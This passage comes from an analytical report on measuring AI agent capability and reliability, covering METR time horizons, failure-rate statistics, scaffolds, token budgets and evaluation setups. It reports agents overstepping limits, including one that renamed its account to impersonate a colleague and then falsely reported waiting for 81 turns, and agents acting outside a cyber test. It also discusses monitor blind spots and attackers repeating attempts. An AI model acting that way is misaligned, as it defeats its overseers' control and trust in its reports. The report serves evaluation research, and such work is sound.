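METR's November update put the 50% horizon of the best recent models at about 40 hours, or a working week. A curve of METR's type drawn through OpenAI's two October success rates, using the geometric midpoint of each time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, roughly 18 times shorter.

Naam's larger ratio of 33 for OpenAI is for 80% success, and the benchmark figure in it is extrapolated. The longest 80% horizon he takes from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. For newer models, he estimates the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on this index. Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's.

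The extrapolation accounts for only part of the gap. Replacing the 9 hours with Mythos Preview's 4 hours still leaves a ratio of 15. This ratio probably understates the gap, because OpenAI's October models were at least half a year newer.

#### Whose hours

The choice of whose working time to measure could account for much more. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled newcomer. If OpenAI instead estimates how long its own researchers would take, the same task will look much shorter in its data. Naam acknowledges this and mentions a difference of up to ten times, but argues that this is too small to explain his ratios. In Kwa and colleagues' experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, which allows a rough correction.

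| How much faster in-house experts are | Remaining gap, extrapolated horizon (9 hours) | Remaining gap, Mythos Preview's horizon (4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 33 times | 15 times |
| 5 times | 7 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 18 times | 2 times | none |

The largest correction would completely remove the 18-fold gap at 50% success. That correction comes from a handful of changes to one organisation's code, and would be smaller for work that needs little inside knowledge. It also depends on what OpenAI's estimates mean. Still, a difference in human speed could plausibly explain most of Naam's gap.

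This would mean that OpenAI's internal data and METR's results are compatible descriptions of the same ability. It would not make the agents more useful to OpenAI, because without help they still fail more than half the time at a job that takes one of its researchers three hours, however long METR would rate that job.

#### Which tasks people hand over

People also choose which tasks to give an agent. A researcher may do a task herself if she expects the agent to fail, which raises the recorded success rate above what it would be for all her work. As agents improve, she may give them harder tasks, and the recorded rate will then rise more slowly than their ability. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

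This makes the growth rates hard to interpret. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The same kind of curve fitted to OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so that horizon doubled roughly every five months between March and October. That is not much slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The fitted 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

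So Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose. There are good reasons to care about 80% success, but horizons at that level are very sensitive to faulty requests. If one request in ten were impossible and OpenAI removed those requests from its October data, the fitted 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 26, while the 50% horizon would rise by about a third. Naam's adjustment for such requests is therefore reasonable, but its size greatly affects the result. The fitted 80% horizons are also less certain than the 50% ones because they lie far below the data's two-hour minimum.

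### Tasks that call for judgment

In its November 2026 update, METR tried to make its benchmark more realistic by adding tasks that no program can grade. Kinniment and colleagues presented the update as evidence on capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research, where much of the work is deciding what to try.

The models did badly at both designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. But on evaluation design, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". Faisal reports that a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar".

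That is a substantial improvement, but these ratings can't be used to estimate a doubling time, because METR has only a few judgment tasks and the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no obvious unit. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's staff describe a similar weakness. According to iXBT, they consider agents worse than themselves at picking promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They mostly credit people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another was not at all sure that people's judgment would stay better than agents' for long. The staff have an interest in the answer, but their opinions and METR's tests together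 suggest that judgment still limits automated research.

### Trials with working developers

METR's productivity trials test agents in real work more directly than benchmarks do. Developers do their own tasks, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one, then compares how long the two groups of tasks take. The developers know their projects well and have to meet those projects' usual standards, so the trials include much of the context that a benchmark leaves out.

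METR found in early 2025 that AI slowed developers down, but concluded in a February 2026 update that more recent models make them materially faster. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

METR's trial lost tasks on which developers most wanted an agent's help. This is the opposite of one of the biases in OpenAI's data, which leaves out tasks that staff don't trust an agent to do. METR now considers the trial design unreliable. Many developers also run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time a single task takes is no longer a good measure of their output. METR is looking at alternatives, including automatic analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

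### When the gap supports an inability claim

The argument is easiest to make about AI research, because OpenAI's data come from that work. Agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when working alone could not replace the company's researchers. The failure rate is weaker evidence against METR's first threat, a tenfold speed-up of researchers, because people can step in when an agent gets stuck and can run many agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at a time.

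The developer must also measure the agent's ability and the danger line in the same units. METR based its 20-hour line on the working speed of skilled newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, and those researchers work ten times as fast as the newcomers, the equivalent line is two hours. The October agents, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, would be just above it. If the researchers are only five times as fast, the line is four hours and the agents are below it. Comparing 2 hours 15 minutes directly with METR's 20 hours would make the agents look weaker than they are, because the two figures would be based on people who work at different speeds.

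If agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks because real work is messier, that gap supports a safety claim when the dangerous task is messy too. Rogue replication is an example, since police and fraud-prevention teams would be trying to stop the agent. OpenAI's data can't show how much worse agents would do against such opposition, because OpenAI's staff were not trying to catch them.

Some cyberattacks are much more like benchmark tasks. An agent looking for a flaw in a program can often check for itself whether its attack works, and developers can train models on this kind of problem. An attacker can also choose easy targets. An agent that breaks into 10% of systems has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one of 20, if its chances on each are independent. A researcher at OpenAI who needs a particular program repaired can't switch to an easier one. Her agent's failure rate is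 therefore weak evidence that the same agent would be harmless if an attacker used it, especially if the attacker is willing to help it.

Even a real gap may not offer protection for long. A constant gap only delays the danger, as stricter grading does. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap delays it by about 18 months. If OpenAI's researchers are ten times as fast as newcomers, Naam's estimate shrinks to a threefold gap, which delays it by about six months.

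The internal data count against a claim that the agent rarely fails, because an agent that completes 46% of its assignments alone fails at the other 54%. A company can't dismiss those failures by saying that its staff work faster than METR's contractors.

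## What average success says about rare failures

An agent that fails at 54% of its assignments may still do very little damage. If it returns code that doesn't run, the researcher who asked for it loses some time. A failure-rate claim might be that a bank's agent changes a customer's record without permission in fewer than one session in 100,000. A success rate provides almost no evidence for or against that claim, because it measures a different event and comes from far too few runs.

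### Failing a task and doing harm

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

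The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions. Only two of them changed anything in the outside world, and those two did the damage. The agent renamed the account and never restored it, and it sent the message to the wrong person. A benchmark would mark this run as a failure because the agent never copied the repository, but an agent that stopped after one turn and touched nothing would get the same mark. If the agent had renamed the account and then found the repository some other way, a grader that checked only the repository and the server would have passed the run.

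Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task from completing it using only authorised actions. An unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure even if the final answer is correct, while stopping early can be safe even though the task fails. The two rates can move in opposite directions, because a more persistent agent may finish more tasks but also overstep its permissions more often.

A failure rate also depends on the unit counted. Renaming the account was about 1% of this agent's actions and half of its changes to the outside world, and it was enough to spoil the agent's only run. By counting actions, the developer could truthfully report that 99% were authorised.

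The same study used Anthropic's Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. This suggests that agents' mistakes persist, but because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents fail or how often a failure does harm.

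### How many clean runs a low rate needs

Suppose that each run has the same probability p of a serious error, and that runs are independent. The chance of seeing no error in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three.

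| Upper limit on the rate of serious errors | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A single serious error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 runs to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Long-task suites are much smaller than this. The suite METR (2026) announced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and six runs of each make 186 runs. If all the runs were independent and none contained a serious error, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would be about 1.6%. If runs of the same task always turned out the same way, there would in effect be only 31 runs, and the limit would be just under 10%.

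The right limit probably lies between these two. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of METR's tasks agree far more often than independent runs would, but they compared passes and failures, and nobody has published the same comparison for harmful acts. Even the lower limit is 160 times too high to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, 186 runs would include no harmful acts 98% of the time, yet a company with 10,000 sessions a day would see about one a day.

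The rule also assumes that the testers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the grader checks only the finished program and nobody reads the transcripts, a record of no serious errors has no value, however many runs it covers.

Kwa estimates in his note for METR that a suite would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band to measure a 99% time horizon. The rule of three also requires 300 runs without a failure to put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The tasks need to be diverse because a suite of similar tasks may not include the kind that the agent would fail at in use.

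Building such a suite for eight-hour tasks would be expensive but possible. Timing one person on each of 300 tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work. A 99.99% horizon would need 30,000 tasks in the band, and timing one person on each would take 240,000 hours, or about 120 years of full-time work.

### Extending the curve to high success rates

An easier approach is to measure success where failures are common and extend the curve to where they are rare. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way as the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if they do, the length of a 99% horizon depends heavily on the curve used.

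Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simpler curve than METR's logistic one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

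2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-day task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-day task. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If h is the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.99), or about one seventieth of h. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

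Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in a later post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton (2026) had persuaded him by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard can rise or fall. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means that failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

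All three curves below have a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Weibull column uses a shape parameter of 0.6, which Ord considers typical of AI agents.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 52 minutes | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 25 minutes | 11 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes 21 seconds | 36 seconds | 8 seconds |
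| 99.9% | 14 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The longest horizon is about twice the shortest at an 80% success rate, 17 times the shortest at 99%, and about 75 times at 99.9%. In this example, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is about a quarter of the logistic curve's, while Ord puts it at a twentieth. The ratio depends on how steep the two curves are.

Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven, so the data do not show which curve is right. He estimates that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Extending a curve therefore does not remove the need to test thousands of tasks, because justifying the choice of curve would require those tests.

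Both of Ord's conclusions also face a more basic problem, which he raised in a footnote in 2025. When tasks differ in difficulty, the average hazard can appear to fall steeply even if it is constant within every task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Overall, 29% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of the attempts that survive eight hours, only about 9% fail in the ninth, because nearly all of them are on the easier kind of task.

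Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Repeated runs offer a way to test for one. If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises, the single two-hour success is less likely than the two one-hour successes, and if the hazard falls, it is more likely.

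This comparison showed no sign of a falling hazard in any model in METR's data. It suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's original suite. In the newer suite, it suggested a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way, but for none of ten models when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The results also depend on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. The apparent rise could also be explained by difficulty for an agent growing faster than human time does.

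The curve, whatever its correct shape, describes only how often agents fail at tasks. Even a perfect estimate of the 99.99% horizon would not measure how often an agent renames an account it shouldn't.

### Experiments that vary task length

Three studies from 2026 deliberately varied task length. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in four length bands, from under five minutes of human time to more than two hours. Each band had the same number of tasks in software, web research and document processing. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the basic scaffold, average success was 76% in the shortest band, then 60%, 51% and 52% as the tasks got longer.

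The average combines kinds of work with very different results. On a scale that gives partial credit, software scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest task bands, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. So the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake. Each band also contained different tasks, so difficulty may have varied along with length.

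Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, partly avoided that problem by lengthening existing tasks. They inserted necessary steps, such as permission checks, or joined several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and plotted success against length for GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. Success stayed steady or declined gradually for the first few extensions, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for website tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks.

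The most controlled test is in Mittal (2026), *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. In one of its four task types, an agent had to follow a chain of links and could see each link only after inspecting the one before. Every step is of the same kind, so a longer chain adds almost entirely more of the same work. These are the results for four of the nine models.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
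|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If Qwen2.5-72B had the same chance of failing at every step, its 87% success rate at eight steps would fall to 76% at sixteen, but the measured rate was 13%. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen runs per entry. Each figure is therefore rough, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

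Mittal also reports that accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This is weaker evidence of a rising hazard because agents rarely recovered from an error, so some later steps were probably wrong only because an earlier one was.

The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and would probably handle more steps before failing. The more lasting lesson is that success can drop suddenly as tasks get longer. Qwen2.5-72B's perfect record at two and four steps gave no sign that it would mostly fail at sixteen. A developer who tests an agent on one-hour jobs and then gives it day-long ones is also extrapolating from short tasks to longer ones, usually with less control over what else changes.

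### Many attempts at a dangerous task

For a dangerous task, a low success rate can be misleading in the other direction. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts at some cyberattack. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

This agent looks weak on a chart of average success, but an attacker who can run it 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

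Even a score of zero may not help a developer much. If an agent fails all of 186 independent attempts at such attacks, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.6%, by the rule of three (95% confidence). At that rate, an agent making 100 attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 2,000. Showing this would take about 6,000 attempts without a single success.

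Whether attempts are independent matters as much here as it does for clean runs. An agent with a 5% average success rate might always break into one system in twenty and never into the others. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen target would then have only a 5% chance of producing any success, unless the attacker could switch targets.

Real agents are somewhere in between. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time.

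The calculation also assumes that failed attempts cost the attacker nothing. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 21%

Detection therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to about one in five, even though the agent is just as capable. For a developer whose model has a low but nonzero success rate, a safeguard claim like this may be easier to support than an inability claim.

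### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Engineers use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce the bad behaviour, even when that probability was tiny, rather than waiting for a model to misbehave. They then studied how the highest probability in a sample of queries grows with sample size.

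Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. In the paper's relationship, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a quarter. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have about a 10⁻⁴·⁵ chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1 in 2,400 chance. The tester can therefore predict roughly when a dangerous answer will appear without having seen one. The paper reports useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

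The forecast depends on whether the test queries are a random sample of those the model will get in use. A new group of users, or attackers who refine their prompts after each refusal, would break that assumption. The pattern among the worst queries also has to continue beyond the data. And the tester has to know which behaviour to look for, because a forecast about chemical instructions would give no warning of an agent that renames accounts.

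A tester can calculate the probability of a particular short answer from the probabilities a model assigns to each token. This doesn't work for a run of 98 actions, where each action depends on what the tools returned. The tester could instead stop a run just before a risky decision, restart it from there a thousand times, and count how often the agent makes the harmful choice. That measures the risk at one decision, but not how often deployed agents will face that decision.

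Testers need far fewer runs if they know how often a risky situation arises and can stage it. Suppose a server's disk fills up in one session in 1,000, and the worry is that the agent will delete the security log to make room. Testers stage 300 sessions with a full disk, and the agent never deletes the log. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the deletion rate of 1% for sessions with a full disk, and therefore 1 in 100,000 for all sessions. Reaching the same limit with ordinary sessions would take 300,000 of them. But this result covers only the one route to harm that the testers thought of.

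### Exposure in aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Regulators wanted the most critical aircraft software to fail less than about once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical test could establish such a rate.

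They also rejected the alternative of running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Multiplying the programs' failure rates gives a very small number, but that number is valid only if the programs fail independently, and establishing independence would take as much testing as establishing the original claim. The same objection applies to an AI agent with an AI monitor. If the agent makes a serious error in one session in 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 100, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000 only if the monitor is no worse at spotting this agent's typical errors than at spotting errors in general. That is doubtful if the agent and monitor are versions of the same model.

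Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. After 30,000 clean runs, the odds are about even that the next 30,000 will be clean. For a company planning a million runs, the same reasoning gives only a 3% chance that all of them will be clean.

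Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the equivalent calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

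Waymo's cars have since driven on that scale, and its analyses have found far fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so this is enough driving to measure the injury crash rate well. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is only a minimum and assumes that no deaths occur.

AI agents have one big advantage over cars because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Claude Opus 4.7's attempt to rebuild gotree cost $251, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost about $7.5 million. A large AI company could afford that, but would struggle to find 30,000 realistic and sufficiently different jobs to test. It could get them by releasing the agent in stages and recording what happens, but then some of the first serious failures would happen to customers.

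Sessions are also harder to add up than miles. A thousand sessions in which an agent answers questions provide little evidence about a session in which it can edit a customer database. The count may also have to start again with each new model. A bank with 1,000 relevant sessions a day would need 300 days without an incident to support its claim of 1 incident in 100,000 sessions, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 within three months.

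## Whether the tested setup matches the deployed one

Changes other than a new model can also make an earlier test out of date. The bank might keep the same model but install a new scaffold, let the agent work for a day instead of an hour, or connect it to the payments system. Benchmark scores also apply only to the setup tested. METR's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes that model in METR's scaffold, with METR's tools and at most 32 million tokens per attempt.

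The deployed system can be stronger or weaker than the tested one.

| Part of the setup | Stronger in use if | Weaker in use if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the company has trained it further since the test | the company substitutes a cheaper version |
| Scaffold | it suits the job better | its designers had a different kind of work in mind |
| Budget | users spend more on each task | the company limits spending |
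| Access | the agent has live internet or wide permissions | the agent has only a few approved tools |
| Feedback | people correct the agent as it works | nobody tells the agent whether its answer is right |
| Filters | an attacker has got round them | the product blocks some requests |

These differences matter most for an inability claim, because it has to hold for every setup that a user, the developer or someone who steals the model might build. A single change in the middle column could make it false. They matter less for a danger claim, since one setup in which the system does the dangerous thing is enough to prove it. A failure-rate claim concerns one product, so the developer can in principle test exactly that product. A safeguard claim fails if the deployed agent can get past a monitor that stopped the tested one.

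### Scaffolds

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at under an hour when it ran the model with Codex, the scaffold OpenAI sells to programmers. That was less than half of what METR measured with its own scaffold. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

METR (2026) made a closer comparison in February, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. For Opus 4.5, it compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, a very simple scaffold. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, so the two were about even. For GPT-5, METR compared Codex with Triframe, which has copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before it carries out the best one. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of samples, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

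One likely reason is that people normally check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan and submitted it anyway.

These results are decent evidence that METR was not underestimating the two models by not using popular products. They do not show how the same products perform when a person corrects them every few minutes, which is how most customers use them. They are also weak evidence about how a scaffold built for one kind of task would perform. METR's scaffolds are general and have not been tuned to any family of models.

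### Token budgets

METR plots a model's horizon against the tokens used to see whether a larger budget would help. It counts any run unfinished at a given token count as a failure. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so METR thought it unlikely that more than 32 million would have changed the result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different pattern in simulated cyberattacks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that success grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Attempts with the larger budget cost AISI about $10 on average, so governments aren't the only ones who can afford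 them.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, offers an explanation. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a strong model's horizon depends heavily on those. No model completed one simulated attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. METR's low-risk argument also used 20 hours, as an upper limit on the horizon that OpenAI's models might reach within six months. If software tasks need similar budgets, an evaluator using a much smaller budget could miss a model that had exceeded that limit.

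For the best models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is rough because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May. Among models from the past year, the growth trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

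*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile METR's plateau with AISI's rising curves. The researchers gave six models more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Usual upper budget | Tested budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
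| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks already had large budgets, so a small gain there fits METR's result. But a plateau for one model is poor evidence about later models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, while most of the later ones kept improving. RE-Bench supplies some of METR's tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that the people collecting data on it expected older models' scores to flatten with more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

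A test can also give a model more help than it would get in real use. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. An agent that drafts a legal opinion gets no such feedback, so the higher score would overstate its reliability. An agent that attacks a network usually finds out whether it got in, so the test with feedback may be the more realistic basis for claiming that an agent can't carry out such attacks.

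Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep the token budget small. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that, without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but it also makes the resulting horizon unsuitable as an upper bound on what a model can do, as AISI acknowledges.

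### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon does not fully specify how much the agent may spend. In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a measure that does, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. Below that budget the agent is the better value, and above it the person is. In a companion note, METR (2026) defines it as the largest x for which

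s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

where s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's. The dollars can cover wages, tokens and the computing needed for experiments.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR concluded that people need about 16 hours to cut training time by 1%, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

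METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026, which was about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, cutting the time by about 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that improvement.

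The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon gets longer as human work gets more expensive, because it would cost more for a person to match the agent's small improvement. If human work is cheap, people overtake the agent almost immediately. METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, so the dollar figures are too. The finding that agents cut training time by only 1% to 1.5% is firmer because it does not depend on wages.

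METR concludes that agents working alone had done little to speed up this research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. METR's scaffold was also inefficient, with experiments taking 70% to 90% of most budgets, though METR doubts that a more efficient one would have found larger improvements. The measure also can't give a horizon once an agent beats people at every budget, because the two curves never cross.

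The curve is more useful than the horizon for a safety argument because it supports a statement such as "This agent, working alone, cut training time by 1.5% for $10,000," and makes clear that nobody has tested what the agent would do with $10 million.

### Conditions that few suites include

OpenAI has spent money on that scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working in parallel, solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, more than 4,000 times METR's allowance for one attempt by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

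The 10,000 agents worked together, which is different from making 10,000 separate attempts. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to other groups. OpenAI also moved agents from other problems when this one looked promising, and switched to a further trained version of the model partway through. A test of one agent with one version of the model would not have covered that system. It is unclear how much the team's size mattered, because the model was also much stronger than GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI did not report how a single agent would have done. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours.

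Memory is another difference. METR runs each attempt independently, on tasks that need no background knowledge, so its tests can't show how memory from earlier sessions would help or harm an agent. A company's agent might keep notes for months on how the company's software works, which would give it some of the context that METR's contractors lack. The notes could also preserve a mistake. If somebody gives the agent permission to edit one customer account on one day, and it records that it may edit customer accounts in general, it may repeat the error in every later session.

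Permissions can increase the harm an agent does without making it more capable. David Rein of METR tested security from inside Anthropic and found, among other weaknesses, "expansive permissions" that agents could exploit, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

Live internet access changes what an agent can do and whom it can affect. OpenAI's mathematics agents could read only a stored copy of the internet. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AISI gave agents live access and turned off the filters that model providers use to block cyber misuse. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the agents acted outside the simulated exercise, and that AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. An isolated test could not have revealed this behaviour, but the incident shows why evaluators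 hesitate to reproduce real-world conditions.

### Use inside the company before release

A test shortly before release can come too late, because the developer's staff may already have been using the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the usual gap between internal use and release at weeks or months. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The 60 days METR allowed for OpenAI therefore looks reasonable. METR chose that number before OpenAI had told it anything about the gap.

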